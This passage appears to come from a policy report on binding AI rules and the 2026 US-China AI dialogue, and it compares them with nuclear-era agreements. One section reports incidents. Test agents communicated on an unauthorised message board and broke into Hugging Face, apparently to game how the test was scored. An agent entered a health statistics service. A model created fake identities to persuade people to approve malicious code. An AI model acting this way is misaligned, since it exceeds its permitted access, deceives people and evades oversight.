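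## Binding AI rules made in the same period

Governments responded to ChatGPT with binding rules as well as the declarations of 2023. In the same period, China, the United States and the European Union all wrote legal duties for AI developers, and the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU, completed a treaty. China was the quickest, with rules on chatbots in force 11 weeks before the Bletchley Park summit.

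### China's measures on generative AI

On 25 November 2022, five days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, and two ministries signed rules on "deep synthesis", a Chinese term for what most people now call generative AI. Sheehan (2023), in *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made*, explains that the rules technically covered most generative AI, but that officials had written them to deal with deepfakes. A compulsory label is useful on a faked video but does much less about a chatbot that answers questions on any subject. The regulator decided that its new rules were not enough and published a second set in draft on 11 April 2023, 132 days after ChatGPT's release.

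ChatGPT is by far the most likely reason for the second set of rules, since the two sets cover almost the same applications and appeared less than five months apart. OpenAI did not accept registrations from China, but sellers on the shopping site Taobao were offering ChatGPT logins soon after its release, according to Sun and Zeng's *China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*.

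The draft made a company offering a chatbot responsible for its content as the producer, according to the English version that Huang, Toner and colleagues (2023) published as *Translation*. The content had to reflect "Socialist Core Values" and be "true and accurate", and companies had to ensure that their training data was accurate and objective. If a model produced banned content, the company had three months to retrain it to prevent a repeat. The draft set fines of up to 100,000 yuan, then about $14,500. Sheehan doubted that anyone could meet some of these demands, because developers train such models on text from millions of websites and the models still make things up.

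The regulator and six other agencies published the final measures on 10 July, and they took effect on 15 August. Sun and Zeng compared the two versions and found the final one much milder. Companies now only had to "take effective measures to improve" their training data. The agencies dropped the fines and the three-month deadline, though they can still suspend a service. They also exempted organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China, and limited security assessments to services that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. Sun and Zeng think that comments from legal experts and companies such as Baidu and SenseTime prompted several of the changes. The final text goes further than the draft by covering foreign services that people in China can use, which the regulator can have blocked.

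Eleven companies had reportedly received approval by 4 September 2023. The total had reached 748 services by the end of 2025, MLex reported in *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). It stood at 1,245 on 31 October 2026, along with 955 applications that run on models already on file, according to the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). The measures are still called "interim", but they have become a routine part of launching an AI product in China.

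The Chinese measures deal with a different problem from the one governments discussed at Bletchley. Sheehan describes control of information as a central goal of all China's early AI rules, and most of the duties in the measures concern what a chatbot tells the public and how its maker handles data. None of the duties concerns loss of control over AI or help with biological weapons. The measures place no duties on a company that trains a very powerful model but does not offer it to the Chinese public.

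China also had a head start. The measures rely on a registry where companies file details of their algorithms, which the regulator had created in 2021 for rules on recommendation algorithms. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) follows those rules back to a dispute over Toutiao, a news app whose algorithms weakened the Communist Party's control over which stories people saw. Between 2017 and 2020, officials tried stopgaps and commissioned studies. When ChatGPT appeared, they already had the registry, some experience of dealing with AI companies and a recent set of rules to adapt.

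A general AI law has taken much longer. China's cabinet announced in June 2023 that it would prepare one. The legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026 but published no official draft (Legal 500, *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*). In the meantime, an article on AI that it added to the Cybersecurity Law took effect on 1 January 2026 (Xinhua, *China approves amendment to Cybersecurity Law highlighting safe AI development*, 2025), and regulators' separate rules for chatbots that imitate human companions took effect in July. China still had no single national AI law in November 2026, when its planning agency promised to speed up the work (Caixin, *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法*, 2026).

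### The US executive order of October 2023

American officials wanted to know about powerful models before their release. In July 2023 Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a Washington advocacy group, said he did not expect a comprehensive framework from Congress that year (Roberts, *AI*, 2023). President Biden acted without one, signing Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 published the Hiroshima code.

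An executive order mainly instructs government agencies. To place duties on companies, Biden used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the government demand information from industry for national defence. The order directed the Commerce Department to collect regular reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations. Outside estimates put GPT-4 well below that, so the duty applied mostly to models that did not exist yet. The threshold was a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

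Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against model theft, and the results of their safety tests. They did not need permission to train or release a model. These rules were much weaker than the licensing system Sam Altman had supported in May, but stronger than the voluntary commitments of July, because companies now had to give the government their test results.

ChatGPT's influence is easier to see here than in Europe, because nothing like this duty existed before. The main statement of US policy in November 2022 was the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was voluntary. The order was also easy to undo. Trump could revoke it with a signature, while a party leaving the test ban treaty has to give three months' notice. The Commerce Department proposed a permanent rule with quarterly reports in September 2024 but never completed it. Republicans had promised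 in their platform that year to repeal the order, arguing that it hindered innovation, and President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office and less than 15 months after it was issued.

Part of the order survived in state law. California's law on frontier AI, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines the models it covers by the same threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The governor of Illinois also signed an AI safety law in July 2026, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a monthly bulletin by the Chinese law firm Merits & Tree.

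### The EU AI Act before and after ChatGPT

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by the risk of their use, from "unacceptable" through "high" to "limited", according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI Act* (2025). For example, a system for screening job applicants was high-risk, while most chatbots only had to be identified as machines. The proposal had no separate rules for a model that could do both tasks and thousands of others.

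Governments had noticed this gap before ChatGPT. In late 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council of the EU, added an article that left most general-purpose AI systems outside the law. France, which chaired the Council next, proposed bringing some of them back in. The Council adopted its position on 6 December 2022, six days after ChatGPT's release, but national ambassadors had already approved the text on 18 November. The text required general-purpose systems to meet some of the high-risk requirements if customers could use them for high-risk purposes. The Commission would decide later how to adapt those requirements.

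Drafts of the EU's AI Act already covered general-purpose AI before ChatGPT's release, but the reason for regulating it changed afterwards. The Council's text still treated such systems as possible components of a high-risk product. In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to impose duties on the makers of "foundation models", regardless of how customers used the models. Developers would have to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, and the makers of generative models would have to publish a summary of the copyrighted material used in training.

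France, Germany and Italy resisted this in November 2023, weeks after the Bletchley summit. They proposed to rely on codes of conduct for foundation models, initially with no penalties. France and Germany each had a promising young developer of such models, and all three governments had just endorsed a voluntary code in the G7. If they had won, a declaration would have displaced binding law quite directly, but the negotiators agreed on a binding chapter in December.

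Under that chapter, every developer of a general-purpose model has to keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The strictest duties apply to models with "systemic risk". The Act presumes this risk when training has taken more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the American threshold. Developers of these models also have to test them, reduce the risks, protect them against attackers and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. American and Chinese companies that sell in the EU have the same duties as European ones.

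The EU might have reached a similar chapter without ChatGPT, given how much the Council had already drafted, but the emphasis on the most capable models seems less likely without it. Goldmann and Plümer found that the European Parliament's basic narratives about AI hardly changed after the release, which is consistent with a legislature adapting a law it was already writing.

The Act became law in 2024, and its duties on general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The EU then began to postpone other parts. The European Parliament approved amendments in June 2026, and its *AI Act* (2026) describes them as supporting companies while keeping the law's main provisions. The Council gave its final approval on 29 June, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). Most duties on high-risk systems, due in August 2026,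 will now apply from 2 December 2027, and the rest from August 2028, as Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The amendments also simplify duties for smaller organisations. However, they extend the Act's bans to AI-generated child abuse material and non-consensual intimate deepfakes (ALFIE, *EU AI Act implementation*).

Birkland's warning about delay applies here. By 2026 the alarm of 2023 had faded from the official language, which was about burdens and competitiveness. Even so, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026), a legal scholar who thinks the Act regulates too much, dismisses the changes as "more cosmetic than real" and says they only gave the EU more time.

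Most of the postponed duties originated in the 2021 proposal. The Commission's powers to enforce the rules on general-purpose models, the part of the Act that ChatGPT influenced most, still began on schedule on 2 August 2026, according to Mills's later article, *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* (2026). It is unclear whether the Commission will use those powers against a leading American company.

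### The Council of Europe's convention

Of the four instruments, only the Council of Europe's treaty creates duties between states. A committee began to study the idea in 2019, and formal negotiations started in 2022, months before ChatGPT's release. All 46 member states took part. So did the EU and countries outside Europe, including the United States, Japan, Canada, Australia and Argentina, according to Data Phoenix's *The Council of Europe opened a first ever international legally binding*. China did not take part, and it was never likely to join a treaty on human rights and democracy.

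The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence opened for signature on 5 September 2024. Its parties must ensure that AI use is consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. They must provide remedies for people whose rights an AI system has violated, and have a way to assess risks before and during use. Each party must also consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban, but decides this for itself. The convention has no chapter on frontier AI. The clause that most clearly reflects the ChatGPT years is about identifying AI-generated content, though the EU and China were already working on that subject before ChatGPT's release.

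Article 3 exempts a wide range of activities from the convention. It excludes national defence entirely. Governments do not have to apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, although those activities must still comply with international law. Research and development on systems not yet available for use is also exempt, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A frontier model that a company is still training would therefore usually fall outside the convention, as would almost anything one military might fear from another's AI.

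The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies working for them. Each party must also address the risks from other private companies, but may choose how. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* lists the choices made so far. Norway will apply the convention's principles to private companies directly. Ukraine will take "other appropriate measures", which leaves the extent of its commitment open. The EU will rely on the AI Act. This could help protect the Act, because once the convention is in force, the EU will owe the other parties some law of this kind and could no longer weaken the Act as a purely internal matter.

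But the convention is not in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by Council of Europe member states (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). In late October 2026, the Dutch database showed 21 signatories and one ratification, by the EU on 15 May. The European Parliament had consented by 455 votes to 101, with 74 abstentions (European Interest, *Parliament approves EU signature of Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification counts only towards the total of five.

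The other signatories are 15 member states, including the United Kingdom, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine, and five non-members, the United States, Canada, Japan, Israel and Uruguay. Countries are still signing, and the Council of Europe (2026) announced Albania's signature in June. The United States signed on the first day, under Biden, but has not ratified. More than two years after it opened for signature, the convention does not bind any of its signatories.

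### What ChatGPT started and what it only changed

China and the United States began work on their instruments after ChatGPT's release. Both were executive acts, which officials could issue without a legislative vote or another country's consent. The AI Act needed a majority in the European Parliament and among national governments, and the convention needed agreement among dozens of states. Work on both was well under way by November 2022. Four instruments are too few to prove a rule, but they fit the claim that shocks more often lead countries to finish agreements than to start them. China's measures are the best exception, although officials were revising a text that was already five days old when ChatGPT appeared.

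Rules that governments made quickly did not always last. The American order ended when a new president took office, while China's measures, which faced no comparable opposition, have grown into a system covering more than a thousand services. The AI Act took over three years to pass, and its chapter on general-purpose models has so far survived a campaign to simplify the Act.

The domestic rules changed little in relations between Washington and Beijing. American officials collected information on models in training, while Chinese officials kept a register of services offered to the public. During the 15 months when both systems existed, each government learned something about its own companies but had no duty to share it with the other. A treaty limiting large training runs would need both countries to keep records like the American ones, and the US order that provided for them has not been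 in force since January 2025.

The convention is no longer the only treaty project on AI. In July 2026, Shanghai hosted the signing of an agreement to found a World AI Cooperation Organization, according to Merits & Tree's bulletin. Such an agreement can create legal duties for its members, such as paying for a secretariat, without limiting what they may build.

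## The AI incidents of 2026 and the talks between the United States and China

People who argued in 2023 that AI was dangerous relied mostly on forecasts, but in 2026 they could point to examples from AI companies' own systems. That year the American and Chinese governments resumed talks about the risks after a two-year gap.

### Mythos and the Hugging Face break-in

Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, caused alarm in the spring. *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (Singer, 2026), published in May, reported that Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had already found security flaws that experts had missed for decades. Singer, who studies Chinese AI at the Carnegie Endowment, expected Chinese models to have similar abilities soon. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, warned that attackers could use AI against American banks on a large scale, and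 urged the financial industry to prepare. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, one of China's oldest foreign policy think tanks, cited Mythos as a sign that managing AI risk had become a global problem, according to the newsletter article *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*.

In July AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test was scored. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In November California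 sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI* (2026). Xiao (2026) notes in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* that a model from the Chinese company Z.ai helped contain the incident.

Two other cases became public in the following weeks. In June an OpenAI agent had entered non-public parts of a statistics service run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) describes a British security test in which an Anthropic model created fake identities and contacted real people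 to persuade them to approve malicious code.

These incidents fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event better than ChatGPT's release did. They were sudden, each had an identifiable target, and they either did harm or showed that AI systems could do harm. People could see that software had attacked a company without having to accept a theory about future AI. In that respect 2026 resembles 1962, when the missiles were visible in aerial photographs.

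The 2026 incidents match the missile crisis less closely on simultaneous discovery, because the AI companies knew first. The Australian government did not hear about the June breach until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The danger also came from a different source. In the missile crisis each superpower feared the other's weapons, whereas the agents and models in the 2026 incidents belonged to American companies that had lost control of a test or misjudged it.

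### The failed start of 2024

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in San Francisco in November 2023, two weeks after the Bletchley summit. Officials from both countries met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. *Keeping the genie bottled* (Sun and Zhang, 2024), a commentary in the state-run China Daily, called the exchange "in-depth, professional and constructive". The meeting produced no decisions and no joint statement, according to China-US Focus.

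Singer's explanation is that the two sides wanted to discuss different things. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while the Chinese brought foreign policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls on chips. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* describes a similar mismatch. The White House and the State Department treated the talks as a matter of national security and technology, but Beijing saw them partly as a way to steady the whole relationship, as climate talks had once done.

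Senior officials met in Beijing that August, and the Chinese account of the meeting indicated that there would be a second round of talks, according to Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round did not take place. The main result came later in 2024, when the two governments agreed on the importance of keeping nuclear weapons under human control. *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), from Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, rated the outcomes of the talks as modest.

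### The Beijing summit of May 2026

President Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Four days after he left, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson said that the two leaders had agreed to hold an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The announcement gave no agenda, but Bessent said that the talks would aim to keep powerful models away from "non-state actors", such as terrorists and criminals, and that they could start within four to eight weeks.

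That would have meant mid-July at the latest. On 21 July, however, the Washington Examiner, citing Reuters, reported that officials were still settling dates for a meeting before Xi's late-September visit to Washington (*US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*, 2026).

Chinese experts had already proposed much of what the two governments would later discuss. Xiao, deputy director of the Center for International Security and Strategy at Tsinghua University, wrote on 12 May that a "sweeping cooperation framework" was unrealistic. Xiao recommended narrow topics instead, including ways for the two governments to communicate about AI incidents. The idea predated the Hugging Face break-in by two months, but the break-in gave officials a better reason to take it up.

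Sun, Xiao's colleague at Tsinghua, wanted to extend the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons to other nuclear powers and to add detailed "red lines". Cai Cuihong of Fudan University supported exchanges on incidents and testing methods, but only if they were reciprocal. Cai thought China would not accept being "passively" included in reviews whose rules the United States had written.

Other analysts at Fudan University cited a Reuters report that the two countries' trade negotiators were now coordinating AI issues, and expected the dialogue to lean towards export controls as a result. The trade teams met often, unlike the diplomats and scientists who had handled AI in 2024. But the arrangement also meant discussing AI safety alongside the chip restrictions that had divided the two sides in Geneva.

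### What the two governments agreed in Washington

In the weeks before Xi's visit, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and accused AI companies of "gambling with our lives". Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, then called for stricter regulation of frontier AI, and Amodei argued that this would require cooperation with China. Trump dismissed such fears as a "sick conspiracy" to help China win, while Chinese leaders and state-backed media called Amodei's warnings "fearmongering" designed to help the United States.

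Officials from both countries met the weekend before the summit, and Bessent concentrated on the incident channel, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published the results in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published them in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The wording on AI differs slightly between the two documents.

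| Subject | White House | Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Status of the talks | "established" | "agree on the establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | "agreed to establish" | "agree to establish" |

The White House also announced that the two sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, yet the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout.

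Both governments therefore confirmed a plan for a channel and regular talks on the risks and benefits of AI. On the available evidence, neither is a binding agreement. The two governments published no signed text on AI and gave no date for any commitment to take effect. The Chinese list also includes the two countries' alliance in the Second World War and the loan of two pandas to Zoo Atlanta, so an item's presence on it does not suggest a legal duty. According to the same document, the two militaries will conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible", but neither government promised a comparable document for AI. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit*, described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement.

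On 10 November, Bessent told a gala in New York that the two countries intended to set up the channel, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). A week later, neither government had publicly explained who would staff it, what kind of incident would require a warning or what the other side should do on receiving one. As of early December, there is no public sign that the channel is operating.

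### The Shenzhen meeting and the "minimum guardrails"

On 19 November, Trump and Xi met for the third time that year, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen. In the New York speech, Bessent had set out two aims for the meeting: a channel for warning of risks and an exchange on how to test large models, according to the Phoenix TV report *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump told NBC the leaders had discussed super intelligence and thought it "good to have at least minimum guardrails". He added that "we didn't get into the definition". Trump described a shared opinion with no specifics yet, although the headline calls it an agreement.

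Bessent gave a more concrete account the next day. He told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first spoke of "any military decisions", but then said that no "major military operation" should start without human involvement. The second, narrower wording would leave out most of what an autonomous weapon or a cyberattack might do in a small clash. Nine days after the meeting, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reported that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

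The Chinese account supports only part of this. The Chinese Embassy in Sierra Leone's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should communicate more, guard against the dangers of AI and keep it "always under human control". Xi had used almost the same phrase at a conference in Shanghai in July, so it restates an existing Chinese position. In the passage on AI, he described what the two countries should do and did not single out military decisions. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) records an agreement to draw up an action plan, but for the relationship as a whole.

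If Bessent's account is right, the understanding goes further than the 2024 one, which covered only nuclear weapons, and includes a subject that the Bletchley Declaration left out. But the evidence for it comes from interviews given by American officials, and a soldier or a lawyer could not yet apply it.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The governments had not announced a date for it by 17 November, and they may have counted the Shenzhen meeting as that round.

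### How the channel compares with the hotline

Some commentators likened the planned channel to the Cold War "red telephone", which had the similar purpose of stopping one side from misreading events and escalating. In Xiao's example, an AI system makes an error or carries out an unintended cyber operation, and the other government, with little time and little trust, takes it for an attack.

But the hotline was simpler to design, because it carried messages between two leaders, who could decide for themselves what counted as a crisis. Bessent wants the AI channel to give swift notice of a "serious incident" involving either country's models, which only works if officials on both sides know what to report. According to EconoTimes's summary of his article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche argues that the two countries have no shared criteria for such incidents and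 no common idea of how to respond.

The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to create in 1987, may be a closer precedent. Al-Sayed (2026), in *Can the United States and China Manage AI Risks*, suggests them as a model, provided that the new channel avoids their limitations. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the AI policy think tank IAPS, lists four jobs for officials in such an arrangement: agreeing on definitions, sharing information routinely, setting up procedures for notifying each other, and reviewing incidents afterwards. The Washington texts cover information sharing in general terms and include a promise of notification procedures, but they don't cover definitions or incident reviews.

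Governments would also depend on companies for information. In 1963 the two governments owned the missiles and knew where they were. An AI incident is likely to begin inside a company, so Washington or Beijing can warn the other only after the company has noticed and reported it. The three-month delay in the Medicare case shows how long that can take. Xiao calls this an "expertise-authority gap", since companies and researchers understand the systems while governments have the power to act. Xiao suggests starting with named contact points in the relevant agencies and building from there.

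In September 2026, Trump and Xi agreed to set up an AI channel, less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. Counting from the alarm over Mythos adds a few months. Washington and Moscow signed the hotline agreement 235 days after the missile crisis ended, but that 1963 document already specified the equipment. The 2026 agreement is a promise to set something up, so it is closer to the stage at which American and Soviet officials were still exchanging proposals.

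### A first step or a sideshow

The talks can be read hopefully because they involve the two governments without which no limit on frontier AI would mean much. The summit series had drawn in dozens of countries but lost agreement on the hard subjects. The China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations argued in May that only China and the United States had the capacity to lead the world towards effective rules. Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, saw the September emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis mechanisms as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized". It also noted that the summit had produced no major breakthroughs.

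People who hold this view do not expect a treaty soon, so they would not count the lack of a binding text in 2026 as a failure. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts a process of at least one to two years, leading to several layers of technical and political contact. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, think an arms control negotiation would be a mistake. They want experts to exchange good practice on shared dangers such as cyberattacks, and would keep export controls off the agenda.

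The other reading is based on what the United States did in the same weeks. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. The rule took effect on the day of the meeting, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). In September Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new restrictions immediately before a dialogue. On the day he met Xi, Trump also said he opposed strong regulation of superintelligence: "Frankly, I won't allow that."

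Many Chinese commentators had expected this. Before the Washington summit, according to Asia Times, they and Chinese state media argued that the United States wanted to talk because it feared losing its lead, and that it would tighten its controls anyway. Xiao criticizes both governments, the United States for saying it wants to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and China for never publicly saying what it wants from the dialogue, which leaves the United States to shape the agenda.

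The chip rule is weaker evidence against the talks than it looks. The United States also tightened its chip controls two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and China still attended. The United States and the Soviet Union kept building nuclear weapons after agreeing to the hotline. Bessent made a similar argument about Shenzhen, saying that human control over military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

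Trump's opposition to regulation is the more serious obstacle. A warning channel does not require limits on AI development, but it does require companies to tell their government promptly when something goes wrong. In June the administration issued an executive order and a memorandum on AI security that called for close work with companies and tests of frontier models, so the US government has some means of learning about incidents. But if reporting is voluntary, the Chinese government has little reason to believe that nothing has happened when it receives no warning.

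Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. If the two governments publish a definition of an AI incident, or name the offices that will report one, that would be stronger evidence for the hopeful reading than another statement of shared interest.

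## How fast each agreement was, and how much was ready beforehand

One reasonable way to measure how quickly governments reached an agreement is to count from the shock, which shows how long they took to respond to it. Another is to count from the first serious talks on the same subject, which shows how long the agreement took to make. *The Study of International Regimes* (Levy, Young and Zürn, 1995), a survey of research on how states create shared rules, addresses the second interval and notes that efforts to reach agreement often take two decades or more.

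| Agreement and stage | Date | Shock | Days from shock | First serious talks | Time from first talks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hotline agreement, signed and in force | 20 June 1963 | End of missile crisis, 28 October 1962 | 235 | US proposal, April 1962 | about 14 months |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, signed | 5 August 1963 | Same | 281 | Geneva talks, 31 October 1958 | 1,739 days |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, in force | 10 October 1963 | Same | 347 | Same | 1,805 days |
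| Nuclear accident notification convention, adopted | 26 September 1986 | Chernobyl accident, 26 April 1986 | 153 | Expert meeting, 28 June 1982 | 1,551 days |
| Nuclear accident notification convention, in force | 27 October 1986 | Same | 184 | Same | 1,582 days |
| G7 leaders' communiqué | 20 May 2023 | ChatGPT's release, 30 November 2022 | 171 | Ministers' meeting, 29 April 2023 | 21 days |
| G7 code of conduct | 30 October 2023 | Same | 334 | Same | 184 days |
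| Bletchley Declaration | 1 November 2023 | Same | 336 | Summit announced, 7 June 2023 | 147 days |
| Council of Europe convention, opened for signature | 5 September 2024 | Same | 645 | Committee study, 2019 | about 5 years |
| US-China incident channel, promised | 25 September 2026 | Hugging Face break-in, July 2026 | under 90 | Geneva meeting, 14 May 2024 | 864 days |

Some of the starting points are matters of judgement. Governments had discussed a test ban before 1958, but Time's *Who called the Geneva test-ban conference?* explains that from 1955 to 1957 Eisenhower would negotiate one only as part of a larger disarmament package. On 22 August 1958 he invited the Soviet Union to talks on a test ban alone. The Bletchley count starts with Sunak's announcement of the summit, so it probably overstates the time officials spent negotiating. The count for the incident channel ends with the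 White House announcement, which Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* dates to 25 September.

The AI declarations came no faster after ChatGPT's release than the test ban treaty did after the missile crisis. The Bletchley Declaration took 55 days longer than the treaty took to be signed. It took only 11 days less than the treaty took to enter into force, even though the treaty first went through a long debate in the US Senate. The convention that followed Chernobyl was faster than both. Binding texts usually take longer, as the Council of Europe convention did, but the two nuclear agreements do not fit that pattern.

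If we count from the first serious talks instead, the AI agreements were faster than the test ban. The test ban treaty was signed four years and nine months after talks began. The G7 finished its code in six months, and the Bletchley Declaration was ready less than five months after Sunak announced the summit.

The counts differ so much because the nuclear negotiators had far more to work with. By October 1962 the three powers had argued about verification for years, and the Western draft of August 1962 already contained the ban they later signed. When ChatGPT appeared, the G7 governments had the OECD's general principles from 2019 but no draft on advanced AI. The closest model for their code, the American companies' promises to the White House, dated from July 2023. The 281 days after the missile crisis therefore covered only the last stage of a long negotiation, while the 11 months after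 ChatGPT's release included almost all the work on the declarations.

### The convention after Chernobyl

The Chernobyl accident is a check on this explanation. On 26 April 1986 a reactor exploded at the Chernobyl power plant in Soviet Ukraine and spread fallout across Europe. The Soviet government took almost three days to disclose the accident, which angered many Western governments, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). Five months later, 94 government delegations at the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in Vienna adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident by consensus, along with a convention on emergency assistance. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed both immediately.

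The drafting itself took less than four weeks. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) records that the agency's board decided on 21 May to convene a group of government experts. Experts from 62 countries met on 21 July and had agreed on both texts by 15 August.

The notification convention entered into force in October, 30 days after three states had consented to be bound. Any three states were enough, whereas the test ban needed ratification by all three nuclear powers. The US Senate had not yet approved the convention, so its 184 days to entry into force are not directly comparable with the test ban's 347. The convention now has 136 parties, including four international organisations, according to the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident*.

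The main duty applies only if a nuclear accident has released radioactive material or is likely to, and the release has crossed or may cross a border and could be significant for another country's safety. The country that has the accident must then "forthwith" notify the IAEA and any country that the accident may physically affect, reporting what happened, when and, where appropriate, exactly where. It must also promptly share any information it has that could help others limit the harm, such as the characteristics of the release and weather data for predicting where the material will go.

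Under the convention, countries do not have to report accidents with nuclear weapons, though they may do so voluntarily. In a chapter of the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA's *International Nuclear Law in the Post-Chernobyl Period* (2006), the lawyer Berthold Moser calls this a regrettable omission and attributes it to the nuclear powers' unwillingness to accept international rules for their armed forces. The five nuclear powers did pledge to disclose weapons accidents that seemed likely to affect a neighbour. The Netherlands wanted countries to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the plant, but the conference left that for the IAEA's board to discuss later. The convention does not require countries to make their reactors safer or to compensate their neighbours. Hans Blix, the head of the IAEA, described it as "the common denominator that was achievable today".

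The convention might not have produced an earlier warning in April 1986. Boris Shcherbina, the head of the Soviet delegation, said officials had not understood the scale of the accident or realised that the contamination would leave the country. A government that made the same mistake could believe it had nothing to report.

### The guidelines that came first

Governments had been considering such rules for much longer than five months. In the mid-1960s, officials working through the IAEA drafted a multilateral agreement on emergency assistance, but gave it up as unattainable. Interest revived after the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in the United States, and the Netherlands, Sweden and the United States proposed that government representatives prepare a convention. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency and IAEA write that the benefits of a binding agreement were clear, but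 the prevailing view was that negotiating one would take time and that advisory guidelines should come first.

Experts met in June 1982 and recommended that countries agree in advance on which accidents to report and what information to exchange. In May 1984, a second group, with experts from 19 countries including the Soviet Union and the United States, worked out the details. The IAEA published the results as *Guidelines on Reportable Events, Integrated Planning and Information Exchange* (1985).

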